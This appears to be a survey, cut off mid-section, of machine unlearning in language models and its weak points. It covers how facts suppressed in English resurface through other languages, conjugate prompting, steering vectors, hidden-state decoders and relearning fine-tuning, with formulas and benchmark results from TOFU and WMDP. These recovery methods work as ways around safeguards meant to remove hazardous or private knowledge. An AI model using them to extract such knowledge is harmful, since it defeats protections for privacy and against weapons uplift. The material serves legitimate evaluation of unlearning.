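# Recovering unlearned knowledge through other languages, encodings and images

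## What unlearning is, and what counts as asking for the same fact another way

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the target is usually a set of facts learned from its training text, and the developer wants to keep everything else intact. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that most unlearning methods work in a single language, usually English. A model that no longer gives a fact in English will often give it when someone asks in another language, in encoded text or with a picture.

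Privacy was the first reason for unlearning. Language models can repeat personal details from their training text, including social security numbers, and both the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data. In *TOFU*, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), the typical case is a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article and doesn't want a chatbot to answer questions about them. Copyright is another reason. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove J.K. Rowling's novels from a model when several AI companies already faced lawsuits over their training data.

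Another target of unlearning is knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network. Developers already train models to refuse requests for it, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer, because a model without the knowledge can't reveal it even when the refusal fails. That argument holds only if the knowledge is really gone, which the multilingual tests put in doubt.

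Retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted text would remove its influence, but almost nobody can afford to do this. According to Eldan and Russinovich, pretraining Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, compared with about one for their unlearning procedure. Retraining also requires the complete original training set, and the developer would have to repeat it for each new deletion request.

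### The main training objectives

Every method below starts from a forget set of examples the model should forget, and most add a retain set of examples whose knowledge it must keep. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes the general problem as a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, where a loss is a number that training reduces. In the formulas, $x$ is a question and $y$ is its correct answer. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives that answer during unlearning, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

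**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards, so that the correct answers in the forget set become less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

The logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss can fall forever. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use a simple classifier to show that each step moves the model by a constant amount, even after the model has stopped giving the answer. In language models this leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, where general ability drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish.

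**Gradient difference** adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set as a counterweight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)] - \mathbb{E}_R[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

**Preference training towards "I don't know"** gives the model something to say in place of the fact. Xiang and colleagues pair a refusal $y_{\text{idk}}$ with the true answer $y$ and apply direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard technique that teaches a model to favour one answer over another:

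$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{idk}}|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable for this purpose and used a simpler version that trains on about a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" together with the retain set.

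**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** drops the refusal from DPO and keeps only the answer to avoid. Write $r = \pi_\theta(y|x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the probability of that answer now, as a fraction of what it was before unlearning. The loss is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F[\log(1 + r^{\beta})]$$

This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely, so examples the model has already forgotten have almost no effect on further training.

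**SimNPO** is Fan and colleagues' repair of NPO. Their complaint is that NPO measures progress against the old model, and the old model knew some facts much better than others. NPO then wastes effort on facts the model barely knew and leaves the well-memorised ones half forgotten. SimNPO removes the old model from the formula and divides by the answer's length $|y|$. With its optional margin term at zero, which is the default, the loss comes to:

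$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

**RMU**, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, goes about it differently. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the contrast, NPO operates on the model's outputs, while RMU changes the hidden representations, meaning the vectors that the model computes between input and output. With $h(x)$ for the vectors at a chosen layer, $u$ for a fixed random vector, and $c$ and $\alpha$ for two constants, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the loss as:

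$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

The left-hand term scrambles what the model computes for text in the forget set, and the right-hand term preserves what it computes for other text. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts RMU among the most widely used methods but notes that it is blunt, because the target is the same point for every token in the forget set.

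### The test beds

Researchers usually test unlearning on TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors from randomly chosen attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs, and write 20 questions and answers about each, so no base model can know them beforehand. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200, a short extra round of training, and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The model learns the facts well. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98.

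To score forgetting, Maini and colleagues compute, for each question, the ratio of the probability the model gives several wrong answers to the probability it gives a reworded correct one. They then test statistically whether these ratios differ from those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and higher is better because a high value means the test found no clear difference between the two models. None of the four methods they first tried reached 0.05, even when forgetting only two authors. With ten authors, Fan and colleagues later reported 0.79 for NPO and 0.99 for SimNPO, against about two in a billion for gradient ascent, although NPO and SimNPO also removed some of the model's knowledge of the other authors. All these scores come from questions in English.

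The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests real knowledge from pretraining. Li and colleagues had experts write four-choice questions on topics close to hazardous ones in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, with the truly sensitive material left out. One version of the paper has 4,157 questions, while *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, or roughly 3,670 in total. The version with 4,157 questions describes an unlearning method called CUT, which pushes the model's representations along a "novice minus expert" direction computed from pairs of prompts, but later papers cite the same work for RMU, which uses a random vector.

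With CUT, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply, because these subjects are close to the knowledge being removed.

The third test bed is a single model, a version of Llama-2-7B that Eldan and Russinovich trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books to see which words became more likely, reasoning that those words carry the knowledge of the books. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the series, with generic substitutes ("Skyball" for "Quidditch"). They used both to estimate what a model never trained on the books would probably predict next at each point in the text,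 and trained the original model to predict that. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero, and the altered model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. Maini and colleagues cite later work that found the removal incomplete.

### Taught facts and pretrained facts

A model learns a TOFU fact during a few passes of fine-tuning, in one language and one wording. A real fact from pretraining may have appeared in many documents, in many phrasings and quite possibly in several languages, so there is good reason to expect the two kinds of fact to respond differently to unlearning.

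Models often can barely recall taught facts outside the language they were taught in. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B, a multilingual model, about TOFU's invented authors in English, and scored its answers by whether they meant the same as the correct ones. Before any unlearning, it scored 93 out of 100 in English and between 10 and 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, found the same pattern in many more languages. Teaching raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.82 in the language of teaching, 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both question and answer were. So when an unlearned model fails to name an invented author's birthplace in Turkish, it may have been just as unlikely to name it before unlearning.

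Pretrained facts could be harder to remove as well as easier to reach. Fan and colleagues split the forget set by how strongly the model had memorised each example, and NPO's forget quality was near zero on the strongly memorised part. A fact that appears on thousands of web pages is presumably strongly memorised too. Maini and colleagues ask what it would even mean to forget a former president, whose name appears in so much of the training text. These arguments are based on how facts get into a model, though, and a direct comparison of taught and pretrained facts under the same method and in the same languages would be better evidence.

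TOFU is artificial, but it allows a proper control. The experimenter can fine-tune the same base model on only the 180 authors to be kept. The resulting **retain-only model**, which some papers call the oracle, shows how a model behaves when it never learned the facts to be forgotten. An equivalent control for WMDP would mean repeating the pretraining on filtered text, so Li and colleagues compare scores with the 25% that guessing would give.

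A model that was never trained on a fact usually still gives the correct answer some probability. In Fan and colleagues' results, the model trained on every author gives the correct answers in the forget set an average probability of about 0.99, and the retrained model, which was not trained on those answers, still gives them about 0.15. The second figure is probably above zero partly because TOFU answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, and because an author's genre is not so hard to guess.

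### Routes and residual access

Eldan and Russinovich encountered the problem of rewording early on. They considered replacing the model's internal vector for "Harry" with the vector for an ordinary name like "Jon". They rejected this shortcut because the model would still have the knowledge, and anyone could retrieve it by making the same swap in the question and then translating the answer back.

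A **route** is one way of asking for a fact and receiving it. Skow and colleagues define it as a pair of languages, one for the question and one for the answer, and call it a native route when the two are the same. English to English is one route to an author's birthplace, Hindi to Hindi is another, and a Hindi question with an English answer is a third. The idea extends easily to scripts, ciphers and pictures, which change the form of the request but not the fact. To keep the fact the same across languages, researchers translate each TOFU question and its answer, and unlearn the same authors in every language.

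To compare routes they need a common scale. Skow and colleagues, whose benchmark covers 174 pairs of language and script, use **residual access**:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{U}} - p_{\text{O}}}{p_{\text{FT}} - p_{\text{O}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct answer on one route, in the unlearned model (U), the retain-only model (O) and the fine-tuned model before unlearning (FT). The experimenter feeds in the question and the correct answer, records the probability the model assigns to each successive answer token, and adjusts for length. $R = 0$ means the probability is the same as in a model that never saw the fact, and $R = 1$ means unlearning left it unchanged.

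As an invented example, suppose that in both English and Hindi the fine-tuned model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 and the retain-only model gives it 0.10. A developer unlearns the fact in English, and the probability in English drops to 0.10. Then $R = (0.10 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0$, and the fact is forgotten on that route. In Hindi the probability only drops to 0.50, so $R = (0.50 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.5$, and half of the original gap remains. The 0.10 left in English is guesswork, but without the retain-only model for comparison it would look like a partial failure.

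$R$ has three weaknesses. It goes negative when a method makes the answer less probable than it would be for a model that never saw the fact, and that unusually low probability is itself a sign that the model once learned it. Where teaching barely raised the answer's probability, as on many native routes outside the language of teaching, the denominator is tiny, so small changes in probability can change $R$ a lot. $R$ also doesn't measure whether the model would write the answer if asked.

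### Suppression and removal

**Suppression** stops a model from expressing a fact that it still stores, and **removal** takes the fact out of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The two can look identical from the outside. Maini and colleagues warned in the original TOFU paper that an unlearning method might change the model's answers only for queries close to a particular one, which would create "a false promise of unlearning". Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove facts, but Xiang and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods turned out to act like suppression.

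Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the correct WMDP answer from the hidden representations of their unlearned models. It did only slightly better than chance, which they took as evidence that CUT does more than mask the knowledge. This evidence is limited because the probe used representations of questions in ordinary English. The knowledge might still be recoverable when the questions are asked another way, or with a more complex classifier.

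The other check is to ask for the fact by another route. A high $R$ in Hindi after unlearning in English proves that something survived, but not what survived or where. Three explanations are possible, and different ones may hold for different methods and facts.

Under the first explanation, the fact is still stored in a form that all the model's languages share, and unlearning blocks only the step that turns it into words, so a question in another language gets around the block.

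The second explanation is that the model stores facts partly separately in each language, so training on English text damages mainly the English copy, and the model can still answer in Hindi from the Hindi copy.

According to the third, languages do share the relevant machinery, but the usual methods change the wrong part of it. If so, updating the right layers or weights should spread the forgetting to languages the developer never trained on.

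## The view that the fact is still stored and only its expression is blocked

This explanation began outside unlearning. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) asked why fine-tuning a language model on one kind of task makes it worse at others. They proposed that a model first infers which task a prompt calls for and then performs it, and that fine-tuning mostly distorts the inference. On this account, the model keeps its old abilities but stops using them on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data.

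If fine-tuning only blocks the expression of an ability, an input that needs the same ability but looks unlike the fine-tuning data should bring it back. Kotha and colleagues tested this with conjugate prompting, which means transforming the prompt, letting the model answer, then reversing the transformation on the answer. Translation is a convenient choice because fine-tuning data is mostly English, while pretraining data covers many languages. Translated prompts restored some lost abilities, including some behaviour that safety training had suppressed. Eldan and Russinovich's swap of "Harry" and "Jon" uses the same method.

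Unlearning is also a kind of fine-tuning, usually on a few questions in one language. On this account, a model that unlearns an author in English learns roughly not to answer questions like the ones it was trained on, and a question in Turkish may be different enough that the model still answers it. But Kotha and colleagues studied general abilities, not single facts, and a translated prompt that works doesn't show where in the model the block is. Xiang and colleagues tested the idea on single facts and then looked for the block.

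### Five languages, varied independently

Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU's questions and answers into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, chosen to separate the effect of language family from that of script. German shares both with English, Turkish only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. They then independently varied the language used to teach the model the facts, the language used to make it unlearn two of TOFU's 200 authors, and the language used to ask about those two afterwards.

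Most runs used Qwen2.5-7B, with Google's Gemma2-9B as a check. The main unlearning method was DPO, used here to train the model to prefer answering "I don't know". The unlearning was repeated on Qwen with five random choices of authors to forget, but limited resources allowed only one run on Gemma.

The classifier that scored the answers agreed with human annotators on 89% of a sample. A simpler score based on shared words agreed with them on only 62% to 68%, depending on the language.

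### How far forgetting spreads

The table shows Qwen's results when the question was in the language used for teaching. The second column gives the score out of 100 before unlearning, and the columns after it give the change in points after unlearning in each language.

| Taught in | Before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
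| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning works almost completely in the language used for teaching, but mostly weakly elsewhere. Skow and colleagues found a similar pattern with far more languages, where fewer than 20% of the alternative routes to the fact were blocked as fully as the one they had trained on.

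In the bottom row, the model taught in Turkish scored 99 when asked in Turkish and 11 when asked in English before unlearning. Xiang and colleagues then trained it to refuse the English questions, and its Turkish score fell by 55 points, give or take 8. If the model kept a separate English copy of each fact, that copy would have contained almost nothing to unlearn, and the Turkish score should not have fallen. The researchers conclude that the English question must reach the same internal concepts that the Turkish answer depends on, even though the model can't turn those concepts into an English answer.

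The same model lost only about 2 points when asked in Turkish about the authors it was supposed to keep, so general damage to its Turkish doesn't explain the drop.

A more mundane explanation, though, is that the model learns to refuse whenever it sees a particular name. An author's name is spelled the same, or nearly so, in English, German and Turkish, so such a model would refuse in all three languages whether or not it stores the facts in a shared form. Qwen's results fit this quite well, because unlearning in English had a large effect on the models taught in German and Turkish, little on the one taught in Russian and none on the one taught in Chinese. Gemma's results fit it less well. Unlearning in English took 60 points off the Russian-taught model and 42 off the Chinese-taught one, although the translations presumably write the names in another script. Gemma could barely answer questions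 about those facts in English either, with scores of 24 and 14. These are single runs, but I would put more weight on them than on the Turkish result as evidence for something shared.

Xiang and colleagues also report that unlearning in English and Chinese, which have plenty of pretraining text, carries over more strongly to other languages. In the table, this is true only of English. Unlearning in Chinese causes less forgetting than unlearning in German in every other taught language.

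The effect doesn't depend on DPO. In Gemma taught in Turkish, unlearning in English lowered the score by 83 points with DPO, 79 with gradient ascent and 60 with NPO. In the model taught in Chinese, unlearning in German, Russian or Turkish lowered the score by 37 to 54 points with gradient ascent, but by at most 4 with DPO. Gradient ascent is also the method most likely to ruin a model, so some of that larger drop may come from general damage rather than from forgetting the chosen facts.

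These results are a weak test of the second explanation, because a model taught in only one language has had little chance to form separate copies of a fact. Xiang and colleagues did teach one Qwen model the facts in all five languages, and its scores started between 92 and 100. After unlearning in English alone, it scored 7 in English, 43 in Turkish, 50 in German, 78 in Russian and 92 in Chinese. Either a block that misses Chinese questions or a separate Chinese copy could explain the high Chinese score. When they unlearned in three languages at once, scores in the other two fell by 58 to 84 points even though neither was used in the unlearning, which is hard to reconcile with fully separate copies.

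### Asking in one language and answering in another

If the model has the fact but can't express it in the language of the question, letting it answer in the language it was taught in should help. Xiang and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction about the answer language to each question. For the English-taught Qwen, the score on German questions rose 61 points, from 11 to about 72. Scores on Chinese, Russian and Turkish questions rose 27 to 30 points. The Chinese-taught model gained the least, 10 to 12 points in every question language.

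These gains come from models that had been taught the facts but had not yet unlearned anything. They show that a German question can retrieve a fact the model learned in English. The first explanation depends on this, but the gains don't show that the fact survives unlearning. Other experiments on forcing the answer language have produced contrary results.

Xiang and colleagues compared the gain for each pair of languages with how far forgetting spread between them. Pairs with larger gains also tended to show more spread (correlation 0.50, rank correlation 0.60). This supports a common cause, but fairly weakly, because there were only 20 pairs from five languages. Other factors, such as similar spelling, could also raise both the gain and the spread.

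### What unlearning changes inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a vector for every token to the next. Research on ordinary multilingual models suggests that the middle layers use a shared concept space, where the same meaning gets a similar vector in any language, and that the last layers turn that meaning into words of a particular language. Xiang and colleagues wanted to see whether unlearning changes the concept space or the conversion into words.

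They fed each question to the model in English and in translation, took the vector at the last token of the prompt, and computed the cosine similarity between the two versions at every layer. In the taught model, the two stayed similar through most layers and diverged near the end, as the model prepared to answer in different languages. When they told the model to answer in English, the late drop was much smaller. After unlearning, the similarity curves were nearly unchanged through the early and middle layers and differed only in the late ones. When they compared the same question before and after unlearning, the vectors hardly changed for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, though the shift was somewhat larger for Chinese.

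One would expect this if unlearning left the stored fact alone and interfered with the answer. But as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, similar vectors don't prove that the model is retrieving the fact. Even unrelated questions get high cosine similarity in these models, which is why the researchers look only at differences between curves. A fact about one author's birthplace could also be a small part of a vector that mostly encodes the topic and form of the question, so the model could lose the fact without the similarity changing much.

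They also projected the vectors onto two dimensions to compare the unlearned model with the original one, before any teaching. The two models' vectors formed separate clusters from the earliest layers, and they took this as a sign that the knowledge was reorganised or suppressed. That seems too strong, because the unlearned model had still learned about 198 other authors and would differ from the original model even if it had lost its knowledge of the two. The right comparison is with a retain-only model, which they didn't include here.

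The late-layer finding also only partly explains the Turkish result. If unlearning in English only changed how the model produces English, its Turkish answers should have been unaffected. The block must act partly on something that several languages share, perhaps a general tendency to say "I don't know" when a question is about those authors. Xiang and colleagues are not quite consistent about this, because they attribute the differences between languages to unlearning disrupting shared representations, then report that it leaves those representations largely intact.

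### Reversing the block with a steering vector

Their last experiment tests the block directly. If unlearning shifts the model's internal vectors in the same way whichever facts it targets, researchers could measure that shift on other facts and subtract it, a procedure usually called steering.

1. Start with the model that has learned about all the authors in English, and pick some authors from the group it is supposed to keep.
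2. Make a copy of this model unlearn those substitute authors. The authors whose facts the experiment will later try to recover play no part in this step.
3. Give the copy and the taught model the same English questions about the substitutes. At each layer, scale both last-token vectors to length 1 and subtract the taught model's vector from the copy's.
4. Add up these differences over all the questions and scale the result to length 1. This gives one direction $g^{(l)}$ for each layer $l$.
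5. Take the model that unlearned the real targets and ask it about them. While it generates each token of the answer, subtract the direction at a few consecutive layers:

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} - \alpha\,\lVert h^{(l)} \rVert\, g^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the model's vector at that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Both models in step 3 read the same questions, so most of the questions' content cancels out, leaving mainly the effect of unlearning.

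This method recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and, according to Xiang and colleagues, 90% in Gemma. It worked best in the middle and later layers. A direction computed only from English questions also recovered facts in the other four languages, and one computed from Chinese questions did about as well. The best scores in Qwen ranged from 38 to 68, depending on the language. The method also worked in Gemma after gradient ascent and NPO, with best scores between 42 and 81.

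This is the best evidence for the first explanation. One direction per layer can't contain forty answers about two authors who weren't used to compute it, so if the model then gives those answers, they were in its weights. The same direction also works in five languages, which suggests that they largely share the same block.

However, the 50% and 90% figures are upper bounds. Xiang and colleagues wanted to measure the most that could leak, so they tuned the strength and the number of layers on the same forgotten questions they used for scoring. A few tuned settings can't supply the answers, so the tuning inflates the amount recovered but doesn't undermine the finding that something was there. The subtracted vector was also large. In Gemma, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, which made it about as long as the model's own vector.

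Random vectors of the same size also recovered a little of the unlearned knowledge. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a large enough random push partly dilutes the block. The random vectors did much worse than the real direction, but in Qwen they were applied at strengths tuned for that direction, so tuning them separately might improve their results somewhat. A stronger control would be to steer a retain-only model, which never learned the facts. Pushing any model away from "I don't know" makes it guess more, and some guesses about an author's genre will be right. Its scores would show how much of the recovery is guesswork.

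The method is less worrying as an attack than it sounds, because step 3 needs the taught model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it for the fact directly.

### Reading the fact from hidden states

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a mathematical reason why a fact can be fully present and never appear in the output. At its last step a model multiplies its final hidden vector $R$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter. Suppose that moving $R$ along some direction $v$ raises every score by nearly the same amount, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Anything the model encodes along $v$ is then almost invisible in its answers. With $S$ for the sensitive content, $Z$ for the next token and $C$ for the text so far,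 they prove that under certain assumptions about noise:

$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S; R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

$I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. $\mu_S$ is how far the content shifts the hidden vector along $v$, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out those shifts are, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. The left-hand bound falls to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, while the right-hand bound doesn't contain $\varepsilon$. A developer can therefore reduce leakage in the output to zero without changing the information in the hidden vector. The theorem proves only that this can happen, and doesn't establish that unlearning does it.

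*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) builds a related case in a very small network. A feature's signal remains just below the threshold at which an output unit responds, and restoring one number in the network partly exposes the signal again. The paper notes that this does not establish that unlearning in language models works the same way.

To check real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder at each layer to write out answers from the hidden vectors alone. They trained each decoder on 80% of the questions in the forget set and tested it on the rest. One question, from a benchmark of news articles, asked for the year of a party. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005.

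The results of Reisizadeh and colleagues also weaken the evidence for removal that Li and colleagues drew from a linear probe. On the WMDP biology questions, their decoder recovered substantial content after unlearning with RMU, even though linear probes had suggested that the unlearning succeeded. It could do so because it writes free text instead of choosing among four options. Their TOFU result may be flawed because the questions about each author are related. If the split put some of an author's questions in training and others in the test, the decoder could have learned facts about that author from the training questions.

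### Whether it holds for facts from pretraining

Xiang and colleagues worked with facts the model had only just learned and removed 1% of them, so they limit their conclusions to simple facts and small deletions. A larger forget set might well change the middle layers too. Several direct comparisons also suggest that recently taught facts are not a fair stand-in for pretrained ones.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones in models that take images as well as text. The models had learned the invented ones by fine-tuning, and their performance on these collapsed much faster under the same unlearning. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues built a benchmark of 28,600 Wikidata facts to study the same difference in text in *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026). An earlier version of that work, *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*, reported that fine-tuning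 a model on the forget set before unlearning made forgetting smoother and retention 10% to 50% higher.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested pretrained facts for suppression. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those of a model that had learned the other year. Formally, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure:

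$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute how much unlearned information remains in a large model's weights, so researchers estimate it with an attack. They unlearn a set of independent facts, fine-tune the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so whatever the model regains on the untrained fifth must already have been in its weights. The steering experiment used the same logic when it undid the block with facts about other authors.

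Deeb and Roger tested this on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers), using dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For every method that left the model's other knowledge mostly intact, the attack brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the original model's. That ratio isn't corrected for guessing. As an invented example, if the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions and the attacked one 61.6%, the ratio would be 88%, but counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, it would be 81%. They also taught a model random birthdays and unlearned those, and they warn that tests on such taught facts may overestimate how robust unlearning is.

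A milder form of the attack doesn't need any of the forgotten facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't include it. Ideally, a model retrained without that content would not recover it this way. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of this recovery, similar to Kotha and colleagues' idea. The theory divides a model's possible answers into those that express the knowledge and those that don't. Unlearning shifts probability towards the second group but may leave the pattern within the first intact, so later training on a related topic can revive it. The theory covers only knowledge that came from fine-tuning.

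There is no retain-only model to compare with for pretrained facts, so Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a sign of suppressed knowledge that doesn't need one. They took questions about subjects such as Harry Potter, removed the identifying names, and subtracted each anonymous version's hidden vector from the original's. In ten models, these differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter but scattered for TOFU's fictional authors, who were not in the models' training data. After unlearning, less knowledge could be recovered from models with more scatter when the attacker put related examples in the prompt, with a correlation of about −0.5. But the direction of the relationship changed with the kind of attack, so scatter can't yet be used as a general test of whether a fact is gone.

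If pretrained facts are harder to remove than taught ones, the case that they survive unlearning is stronger than Xiang and colleagues' own experiments could show. This doesn't strengthen the case that languages share a single store, because neither Deeb and Roger nor Reisizadeh and colleagues varied the language, and a fact that a model read in several languages during pretraining could easily have been stored in more than one place.

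## The view that facts are partly stored separately in each language

A model trained on English and French text about the Eiffel Tower might store the tower's location separately for each language, so that unlearning it in English leaves it available in French. The two records are unlikely to be completely separate, because Xiang and colleagues saw forgetting spread to languages they had not used for unlearning. But if the records overlap only partly, a developer could erase everything the model uses to answer questions in English and still leave enough for it to answer them in French.

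Most of the evidence comes from knowledge editing, where researchers alter one stored fact by making a small, targeted change to a model's weights. They can then ask about the fact in other languages to see whether the model's answers change there too.

### Facts a model knows in only one language

If every language reads from the same store, a model that knows a fact in one language should usually know it in others. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, checked this with about 35,000 facts from Wikidata in 13 languages, written as sentences for the model to complete. They counted a fact as known in a language if the model completed at least one of three phrasings with exactly the right answer. On average, four models with 7 billion parameters each knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language, and 11.8% in a typical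 one. (The abstract says full sharing could raise accuracy in the best language by up to 150%, but going from 27.6% to 42.5% is a rise of about 54%.)

Gaps like these could come from separate records, or from a shared record that the model can't always express in every language. Xiang and colleagues' English-taught model did far better on German questions when they let it answer in English. Two of the four models that Ifergan and colleagues tested, Llama-2 and Mistral, are mainly English models and may write Hebrew or Bengali too badly to produce an exact answer.

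A model that answers correctly in two languages may have learned the fact separately in each, so Ifergan and colleagues tested for sharing by editing facts in the model. If they edit the model to give a false birthplace for someone in English and it then gives the same false birthplace in French, the two languages probably draw on some shared knowledge.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their standard example edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME belongs to a family of methods called locate-then-edit.

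1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and record its internal vectors while it predicts "Paris".
2. Run the same prompt with the words "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that the model loses the answer.
3. Copy the original vectors back for one word at a time and a few layers at a time, and see where this restores "Paris".

A feed-forward module is the part of a layer that works on each token separately. Over about a thousand prompts, the feed-forward modules in the middle layers had a decisive effect while the model was processing the subject's tokens. Meng and colleagues concluded that these modules retrieve stored information about the subject.

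The edit treats one such module as a memory. The subject's last token produces a vector $k^*$, the key, and a weight matrix $W$ turns it into a value $Wk^*$ that carries facts about the subject. ROME averages the key over several contexts, then searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the model say "Rome". It writes the new value with this change to the matrix:

$$\Delta W = (v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

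The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and it steers the change away from directions that other facts use heavily. If you multiply $\Delta W$ by $k^*$, the fraction becomes 1, so the edited matrix returns exactly $v^*$ for the Eiffel Tower. For any other key $k$, the edit adds the same vector multiplied by a number $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

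The edit has its full effect when $\alpha$ is near 1 and almost none when it is near 0. A French question gets the new answer from this layer only if the French name of the tower produces a key similar to the English one. Two later methods build on ROME. MEMIT writes many facts at once across several layers, and AlphaEdit also confines the change to directions that existing keys hardly use.

Editing experiments are relevant to unlearning because a successful edit should replace the old value. If an edited model outputs "Rome" in English but still outputs "Paris" in French, its weights must still contain the information needed to produce "Paris". Unlearning the fact through English could likewise fail to remove it. However, a model that doesn't output "Rome" in French doesn't necessarily output "Paris" either. Many editing experiments check only whether the new answer appears, so they are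 weaker evidence about whether the old one remains.

### Edits that stay in one language

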